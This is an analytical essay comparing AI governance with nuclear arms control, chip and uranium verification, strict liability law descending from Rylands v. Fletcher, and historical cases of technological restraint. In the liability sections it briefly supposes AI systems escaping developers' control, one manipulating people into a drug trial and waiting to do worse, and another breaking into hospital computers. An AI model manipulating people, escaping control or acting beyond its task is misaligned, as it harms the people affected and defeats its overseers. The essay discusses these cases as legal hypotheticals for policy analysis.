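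A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, no state except North Korea has openly tested a weapon since 1998. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. The near-halt in testing shows that states sometimes follow a rule that does not legally bind them, at least while they expect their rivals to follow it too.

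### The spread of the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main reason people cite nuclear weapons as a case of successful restraint. Every member except the five states that had already tested a bomb promised not to acquire one, and those five agreed to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025). That number includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

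In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

| State on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Probably had a bomb by 1967, but has never confirmed it |
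| India | Tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 |
| Sweden | Gave up its weapons plans and ratified the treaty in 1970 |
| Australia | Considered a bomb, then ratified the treaty in 1973 |
| West Germany | Ratified the treaty in 1975 |
| Japan | Studied the option, then ratified the treaty in 1976 |

Of the states on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by his date. Half of the listed states eventually built or tested a nuclear device, and Pakistan and North Korea, which he left out, later did so too. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) counts nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026. That is far below Kennedy's range. But people often make such forecasts to prompt action, so one that proved too high is weak evidence that any particular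 policy worked.

The states that gave up nuclear weapons or stopped pursuing them are better evidence. About 30 states have at some time explored building a bomb, and ten have built one. South Africa is the only state to have made its own weapons and then given them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union, although they had never controlled the launch codes. Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan are among those that stopped before building one. These cases disprove the claim that every state able to build a decisive weapon will do so.

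Restraint among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not show that the treaty caused it. South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons largely because the United States, which protected them, threatened to withdraw its support. South Africa gave up its weapons as the Cold War and white rule were ending. States may also join because they have already decided not to build nuclear weapons. Suppose 150 states have no interest in these weapons and all join, while ten states want them and stay out, and five of those ten build them. The proliferation rate would then be zero among members and 50% among non-members, even if the treaty had not changed any state's decision.

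Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from this selection. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, found that members were less likely to start weapons programs, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. To account for selection more fully, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, used the other treaties each state had joined to estimate its general readiness to make such commitments. After adjusting for that readiness, they found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

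This result makes it more likely that the treaty helped, but a state's readiness to sign treaties differs from its private desire for a bomb, which no data set records. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret weapons programs while they were members, so signing did not always reflect or lead to a decision to abstain. The treaty probably slowed the spread of the bomb somewhat, and alliances and threats probably contributed a good deal.

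The bargain is now under strain. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to it and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. If inspected sites can still be attacked, other states have less reason to accept inspectors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had given up its warheads in return for assurances about its territory, probably also weakened the case for disarming.

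### Warheads, and the limits left in late 2026

The five recognized states did not begin to disarm when they signed. The world's stockpile grew from about 39,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,300 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen to 12,187, 83% below the peak. Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials often credit recent arms control agreements for the decline, although most of it happened in the 1990s. In 1991, American and Soviet leaders announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The end of the Cold War probably did more to reduce stockpiles than any agreement, but treaties let each side check the other's cuts.

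The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

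New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) blames the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Russia or China. But China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller.

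As of December 2026, no treaty caps the number of American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still limits who may have the weapons, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty limits where its members may test them. A 1967 treaty bans them from orbit, and regional agreements ban them from Latin America, Africa and several other areas. A treaty that bans them outright took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

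### Eighty years without nuclear war

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Some scholars credit a norm, often called the nuclear taboo, under which leaders regard such weapons as unthinkable in ordinary war. Fear of retaliation is a rival explanation, but it doesn't explain well why nuclear powers held back against opponents without the bomb, as in the American war in Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Britain's war over the Falkland Islands. Those wars are therefore the best evidence for the norm, though not conclusive, because nuclear weapons would have been of little military use in some of them and using them would have angered allies.

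The norm may also be weaker among the public than among leaders. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. A clear majority said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

Leaders still say they support the norm against nuclear war. In a declaration at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

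The danger of nuclear war may have been substantial despite eight decades of restraint. By the rule of three, 80 years without a nuclear war show only that the chance of one was probably below 3/80, or about 4% a year. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, but a war within the next 70 years would be more likely than not.

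Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further, but only partly, because an all-out war would leave survivors, possibly billions. It hardly affects the evidence on limited use, since almost everyone would have survived a single bomb dropped on a battlefield. The record of non-use is therefore better evidence for a norm against limited use than for a low risk of all-out war.

Near misses are part of the evidence on how far nuclear weapons were restrained. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but others, including Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other crew members remembered it less dramatically.

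The second case is better documented. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off and missile crews went on alert. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

In the 1979 incident, independent sensors caught the mistake, as the designers had intended, so a critic could fairly count it as a success for the safeguards. On B-59, however, the outcome depended on who happened to be aboard, if the officer's account is right. The incidents show that peace depended partly on luck, which a count of peaceful years would not reveal, though nobody can derive a reliable yearly probability from them. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert.

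### Inspecting uranium and inspecting chips

Proposals to control AI chips like uranium need someone to check that states comply. Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people in AI often don't distinguish between two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the IAEA checks within individual states that civilian material stays in civilian use. In the other, arms control verification, rivals negotiate what each may see of the other's weapons. Arms control verification can involve very intrusive visits or, as with the test ban's network of sensors, no visits at all.

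The IAEA's task is to detect in time whether a "significant quantity" of nuclear material has gone missing. It defines this as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, either 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors add the material a plant received to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped out and the closing stock, and ask the operator to explain any difference.

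Measurement error makes it difficult to detect a theft of plutonium at a large plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the error on the balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. For a 95% chance of detecting a theft and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 260 kilograms, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and resident inspectors. It takes dust samples too, because inspectors can tell from a single particle how far someone has enriched uranium.

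Nuclear inspections work best at sites the inspectors know about. In the 1980s Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while it ran a secret enrichment program. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained broader powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in states that agree to them.

Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips suit this kind of control because inspectors can detect large clusters, suppliers can deny chips to a buyer, the chips can be counted, and very few companies make the best ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. It cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up with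 today's suppliers.

This overstates the contrast between uranium and chips. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the industrial capacity to enrich it is scarce, and that capacity has to be built, just as chip production capacity does. Nuclear controls were evaded too, when a Pakistani network sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, but they still slowed some buyers down. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls can keep competitors from catching up for a time.

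Counting chips could be easier than weighing plutonium. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, like a fuel rod in a reactor, so inspectors can account for chips exactly. Chips also wear out or become outdated within several years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia, so a hidden stock of chips loses its value. But small gaps would matter. If a country has five million advanced chips and inspectors cannot account for 2% of them, 100,000 are missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, a realistic speed for a leading chip of 2023, they could perform the 10²⁶ operations specified in California's vetoed bill in 29 days.

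It is harder to learn what the chips are doing. Uranium enriched to 90% is evidence of a military purpose, because power stations have no use for it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no such line between civil and military use, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They draw the nuclear line too sharply, because enriching uranium for a power station already takes about two-thirds of the work of enriching it for a bomb. Still, an inspector can measure enrichment, but can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was used for a forbidden training run or to run a chatbot.

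AI also has no natural equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. AI Frontiers notes that a first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so any threshold for computing power is partly arbitrary. The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, the number of chips that inspectors must not miss would fall to an eighth in two years, as if the plutonium threshold had dropped from 8 kilograms to 1.

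Daley examines a limited agreement in which the United States and China would announce every training run above a set size in advance. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. This would provide warning without limiting what either side may build. Daley mainly worries that each improvement in verification can worsen another problem. Detailed records would reassure the other side but could expose secrets about how a model works. If the parties make the records less detailed to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks. The same conflict between verification and secrecy caused the quarrel over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

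Both sides must also want such a bargain. Daley points out that a country which expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rival. Nuclear arms control depended partly on the superpowers accepting that each could destroy the other, and AI may not produce a comparable stalemate. Panda likewise says the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical.

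Panda nevertheless advises AI specialists to do the technical work before the politics are favorable, and a nuclear precedent supports that advice. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured an explosion at each with their own instruments. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

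## How courts extended liability from burst reservoirs to other dangers

Treaties, codes and licenses control a technology before it does harm, while courts usually act afterwards, to decide who must pay. Judges also reason by analogy, but under tighter rules than advocates do. They must compare a new case with decided ones and explain which differences matter, and their answer binds lower courts. They need to decide only whether the reason for the old rule covers the new facts, not whether the new danger will turn out like the old one. One famous line of such reasoning began with a burst reservoir, and some lawyers want to extend it to AI.

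### Cattle, water and boilers

In 1860 a new reservoir for John Rylands's textile mill in Lancashire burst into disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The engineer and contractor had noticed the shafts and been careless about them, but Rylands had not known of any weakness, and the law of the time did not make him liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. Fletcher therefore could not win a claim for negligence, which requires the victim to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

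Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints the final opinions in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), which the mine owner won. The judges held that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there "at his peril." This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even after taking reasonable care. Justice Blackburn reasoned by analogy from the law on cattle, which already made farmers pay when their animals ate a neighbor's corn. A reservoir owner had likewise brought in something harmless while confined, knowing that it would do damage if it got out. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land. A miner has no claim if water gathers during ordinary use of the land next door and drains into the mine, but the landowner must pay if they brought the water in.

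New York's highest court refused to apply this rule to a steam boiler in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). The boiler had exploded at a paper mill and flown through several of Harvey Losee's buildings. A jury cleared two trustees of the paper company of negligence, but Losee argued that they should pay regardless. Judge Earl rejected the comparison with cattle. He reasoned that cattle are known to stray, so the law presumes that an owner who lets them out is at fault, and that nothing similar is true of a machine. He thought fire was a better comparison, because it also does damage if it escapes, yet American courts made its victims prove negligence.

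Earl argued more broadly that "we must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," and that sharing in the general good compensates the neighbors. That bargain is fair only if the risks and benefits fall on much the same people. Earl also wrote that the owner of a burst dam should pay only if negligent, so he rejected the English rule itself as well as its extension to boilers.

### Johnstown and the count of states

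In *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, Shugerman (2000) read the state decisions and found that between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s, 15 states and the District of Columbia solidly accepted the *Rylands* rule, nine more leaned toward it, five wavered, and only New Hampshire, Washington and Kentucky consistently rejected it. This contradicted legal historians' long-held belief that most American courts followed *Losee* until the mid-twentieth century.

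He argues that dam disasters, above all the Johnstown flood of 1889, were the most direct cause. Two months after the flood, the influential *American Law Review* discussed it at length and recommended *Rylands* as the best answer to such cases. A month before the flood, Ohio's supreme court had required proof of fault in a case about an exploding boiler, but it adopted *Rylands* in January 1891. Pennsylvania's court had rejected the rule in 1886, saying that "trifling inconveniences" must give way to the coal industry. In 1891, three judges who had joined that decision voted for liability, and the court held Andrew Carnegie's company liable without fault for damage from its coke ovens. Carnegie had belonged to the club that owned the Johnstown dam.

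Shugerman also tests other explanations for the rule's spread. The rule kept spreading during the depression of the 1890s, which is evidence against the idea that prosperity made judges less protective of industry. It also did better in Republican states, which makes it less likely that populist politics turned judges against big business. He suggests that state judges responded to public fears because many of them had to win elections, while federal judges, who had lifetime appointments, mostly ignored *Rylands*.

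The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. By his dates, at least 11 of the 24 states that accepted the rule or leaned toward it did so before the Johnstown flood. He links California's adoption of the rule in 1886 to earlier floods there, including one the month before, but the case that adopted it concerned blasting. He also counts a single approving citation as acceptance if no later decision in the period cast doubt on it, although a judge can cite a rule without relying on it. The Pennsylvania judges never formally adopted *Rylands* and said that coke ovens differed from mines. The flood probably sped up a change that was already under way, much as disasters helped legislatures pass bills they had already drafted.

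Strict liability might not have helped the people of Johnstown. Shugerman thinks their lawsuits failed mainly because the club was a corporation, which shielded its members' personal wealth. The same problem arises whenever a company can cause more damage than it can pay for.

### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts now apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, lists six factors for courts to weigh. *Legal Liability for Dam Failures* (Binder, 2002) applies these factors to dams. The table extends them to household electricity and to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

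| Factor favoring strict liability | Reservoir above a town | Household electricity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Low in any one year | Low in any one home | Disputed |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Usually limited to a person or a building | Yes, if a model helps with a major attack or escapes control |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Partly true, since inspectors can miss hidden flaws | Mostly untrue, given codes and safety switches | True at present, since safety methods are unreliable |
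| Not in common usage | True | Untrue | True of developing models, untrue of using them |
| Unsuitable for its location | True | Untrue | Hardly applies, since models work anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Often untrue | Untrue | Disputed |

Household electricity clearly fails the test, and Shugerman cites early decisions consistent with that result. In 1895 a New York judge excluded gas from *Rylands* because it was "universally used," and in 1898 a Missouri court declined to apply *Rylands* to electricity.

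Whether strict liability applies to reservoirs is less settled than the rule's history suggests. Binder concludes that the nature and extent of the risk count most in practice, and that a large hillside reservoir above homes may well qualify for strict liability. Florida applied it in 1975 after a settling pond released a billion gallons of phosphate slime. But in 2002 Binder reported that a slight majority of states rejected strict liability for dam failures, the kind of accident that gave rise to the rule. Such counts are rough, since Binder cites a 1919 Nebraska decision and a 1920 California decision against strict liability for dams, while Shugerman cites both in support of *Rylands*.

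Whether strict liability applies to AI depends largely on how courts define the activity. The *Restatement*'s comments distinguish water in a city reservoir from water in household pipes, and high-voltage lines from the wiring in a home. By the same reasoning, training and releasing a frontier model, which only a few companies do, is a different activity from everyday uses such as asking it for a recipe. Developers could then face strict liability while ordinary users did not.

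The *Restatement (Third)* of 2010 is less favorable to that argument. It reduces the test to two conditions, and a victim must prove both. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Its comments treat electric lines as common usage because they reach nearly every home, even though one company may run them all. A developer could argue that a model used in homes, offices and hospitals is in common usage too. This defense gets stronger as AI spreads, even if the models also become more dangerous.

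A good reply draws on the reason for the exception. People can reasonably accept some uncompensated risk from one another's cars because most of them drive. A bystander harmed by a frontier model has not imposed a similar risk on its developer. Courts have also treated extreme versions of an activity differently from ordinary ones. Washington, one of the three states that had rejected *Rylands*, imposed strict liability in 1972 after a gasoline tanker fell off an overpass and exploded, although ordinary driving remains subject to negligence. Judges could draw a similar line around the most capable models, but supporters would be safer asking a legislature to write it into law.

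### Weil's proposal for AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. His main objection to negligence is that it covers too few decisions. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if those tests were inadequate and releasing the model was a bad idea.

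Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model, and the expected harm to outsiders is $1.5 billion even after every customary precaution. The release is profitable under negligence law, but under strict liability the company would lose money, so it has a reason to wait or find better safeguards. The government does not have to know what those safeguards are. Weil considers this the main advantage over detailed rules, because developers know their own systems better than regulators do.

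Some harms are too large for any company to pay for, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

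Punitive damages for small accidents can cover the cost of a catastrophe only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. The most they can cover is the number of small accidents per catastrophe multiplied by the most a company and its insurers can pay for each one. If that limit is $20 billion and a million deaths are valued at $10 trillion, it would take 500 small accidents to cover a catastrophe that killed a million people. Ten would cover only 2% of the loss. Covering the extinction of eight billion people would take four million. Weil accepts the general point and says that governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do drugs, if small accidents turn out to be rare.

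American law is also an obstacle to payments on this scale. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above about nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a warning accident did $10 million of harm, that guideline would allow about $90 million in punitive damages, but the example above requires $20 billion. Legislators might have to collect the money as a fee or tax on risk instead.

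Critics usually object that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost, and that if they are not, a slower release is the right result. This reply is sound for benefits that customers pay for. But a company whose model led to a cure for a disease would collect only part of the cure's value while paying for all the harm the model did, so it might withhold a model worth releasing. Weil recognizes the same gap in safety research, which developers underfund because everyone shares the benefits, and he recommends prizes and subsidies for it.

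Misuse is a harder problem for the analogy. Binder notes that the owner of a reservoir is generally not liable if a saboteur breaks the dam. If courts kept that exception for AI, developers would escape liability for many of the worst crimes that people might commit with their models. A supporter of the analogy could answer that a developer, unlike a reservoir owner, supplies its model to strangers and can foresee that some will abuse it. That difference is real, but it is a reason for a new rule, because the *Rylands* rule does not settle the matter.

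Weil also concedes that liability does little about election interference or other diffuse harms with no obvious plaintiff, and that governments are largely immune from suit. Developers might move abroad, although treaties could make foreign courts enforce judgments against them.

### The nuclear alternative

Congress took a different approach to nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry must pay for an accident and requires insurance up to the cap. Each plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any costs above that. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

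The act makes it likely that victims of a moderate accident will get paid, which ordinary liability did not achieve at Johnstown. It also gives every reactor owner a financial reason to care about safety at other owners' reactors. Its weakness is that it caps the industry's liability. If an accident cost $100 billion, the industry would pay about 16%, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

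In a 2024 paper on nuclear power as a precedent, Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers would have strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents and certain near misses, and would have to insure against them. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as they have in nuclear power. Weil rejects a cap for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, since a company has no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe by following rules, as engineers can with reactors.

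His objection to the cap is right in principle, but removing it may change little. Japan put no limit on the liability of the company that owned the Fukushima plant. After the 2011 accident, compensation ran to tens of billions of dollars, and the government had to finance the company and take control of it. A company can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover, even if the law sets no cap. Required insurance is therefore the most useful part of the nuclear model, with or without a cap. An insurance pool for AI would be harder to set up, because only a few frontier developers could share the cost and insurers have no long record of claims to base prices on.

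### The liability bills of 2026

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would not override stronger state laws.

This resembles *Rylands* in making developers liable for what escapes their control. Its reach would depend largely on whose intentions count. If a model broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, nobody would have intended the break-in. If a criminal asked the model for help with the same attack, the user would have intended it but the developer would not. A court that considered only the user's intentions would leave the victim of the criminal's attack without a claim under this provision.

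Other proposals differ over what a victim must prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model state law under which victims of catastrophic harm would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Its one-page summary calls this the rule for "every other ultra-hazardous activity," but liability is capped for nuclear plants, and some states require proof of negligence for dams. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is closer to ordinary negligence. According to Stone, a lawyer who summarized it, developers and deployers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

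Some bills would instead limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered AI developers protection from lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat (2025). Disclosure can help buyers and regulators, but protection from lawsuits reduces the financial pressure on developers to prevent harm.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability rules after incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing, before a developer has sold anything. *Rylands* suits such cases better than product liability law because it held a mill owner liable for water he was not selling. Courts would still have to accept that a model can "escape" from a company's computers as water escapes from land. *Reservoirs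 of Danger* has already extended the comparison to personal data, arguing for strict liability when companies' stores of it leak.

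## Studies comparing many technologies that were or were not restrained

Dams, electricity and nuclear weapons are single cases, and an advocate can usually find another technology whose history supports the opposite conclusion. Several researchers have instead collected many cases to learn how common restraint is and what makes it last. Most of them set out to find technologies that people had given up, so their collections are more useful for learning what makes restraint last than for estimating how common it is.

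### Lists of abandoned technologies

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading, then chose promising ones to investigate. The list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases and 11 that the group considers plausible, including airships, fracking and nuclear explosives in construction.

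The cases AI Impacts investigated are nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It puts the value of challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, plus 100,000 to a million lives. However, researchers never gave up challenge trials altogether, and ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

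These sums are large, but it is unclear who could have collected them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt the cases, since the real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A vaccine maker, for example, might have earned little extra by selling its doses two months earlier. Restraint on geoengineering is harder to explain this way, because a country that enjoyed only 5% of the benefit would gain $50 billion to $500 billion a year at a cost of at most $10 billion. But few governments have really faced the temptation yet, because most of that benefit lies decades ahead and a government that acted alone would risk being blamed for any drought that followed.

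The case studies are more informative about how restraint works. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they tend to be cautious even when delay is expensive. Small scientific communities also have a lot of influence over a young field, though the restraint they impose can be fragile. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

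Matthijs Maas, who compiled the catalogue of AI analogies, searched more widely and made a longlist of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need further study. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes accidental delays as well as deliberate decisions. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

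Many of these cases are poor evidence about restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but they were not resisting it. The US military put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then lost interest as communications satellites did the job better. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, but he thinks his list is more likely to be too short than too long. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, forget the ones that nobody built, and tend to assume that an unbuilt machine would never have worked. He is probably right that histories leave out many cases of restraint, but a longer list would not show how often restraint succeeds, because it would still leave out the technologies that people tried and failed to restrain.

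### Encryption, gene splicing, cloning and biological weapons

Comparisons that include failures are better for learning what makes restraint work. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people already want to copy parts of their governance for AI, and because they differ from one another. He concludes that governments control physical things more easily than information, and that rules last only while the people doing the work accept the reasons for them.

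Encryption is his clearest example of failed restraint. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to stop public funding of encryption research. It also told an engineering society that a planned symposium would break arms export law. After Congress held hearings, the agency began talking openly with academics in 1979, and they agreed to a limited security review. That agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption, which the government still treated as a munition.

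The benefit at stake was therefore large, and violations were almost impossible to detect because anybody could copy the software. Supporters of one program exported its code as a printed book. Foreign governments and criminals who wanted strong encryption could get it. The controls mainly held back ordinary products, and they left weak options in technical standards. Researchers were still finding these weak options in 2023, in radios used by emergency services.

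Scientists had more success with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments because they feared creating bacteria that resist antibiotics or cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. According to Berg, every research center observed the halt. The sacrifice was small, because the halt delayed some experiments by only a year or two and the industry they led to still developed. Outsiders could not easily have detected a violation in an ordinary laboratory, but academic scientists, unlike a company working in secret, had little to gain from results they could not publish.

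Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of this success. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban recombinant DNA research. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones. The rules did not prevent Cambridge from later becoming a center of the biotechnology industry, though with Harvard and MIT there, it might have become one without them.

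The restriction on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and 30 years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Governments never agreed on a binding global treaty, but many countries banned the practice. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the restriction has held simply because very few people want clones. The procedure also fails often in animals, which would deter most clinics. A DNA test could expose a violation, but only if someone thought to compare the child with the donor.

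Editing the genes of embryos may have a larger market, because it could protect children from disease, and the restriction on it has already failed once. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other researchers had known about the project and did not stop it. A court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

Biological weapons show how badly restraint can fail when nobody can check it. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972. Giving them up was a modest sacrifice for a country with nuclear weapons, because germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. But violations are very hard to detect, since a vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret program for many years. Carlsmith compares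 this to the danger of secret AI research under an international agreement. A Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar as its government was starting to use gene splicing to develop weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

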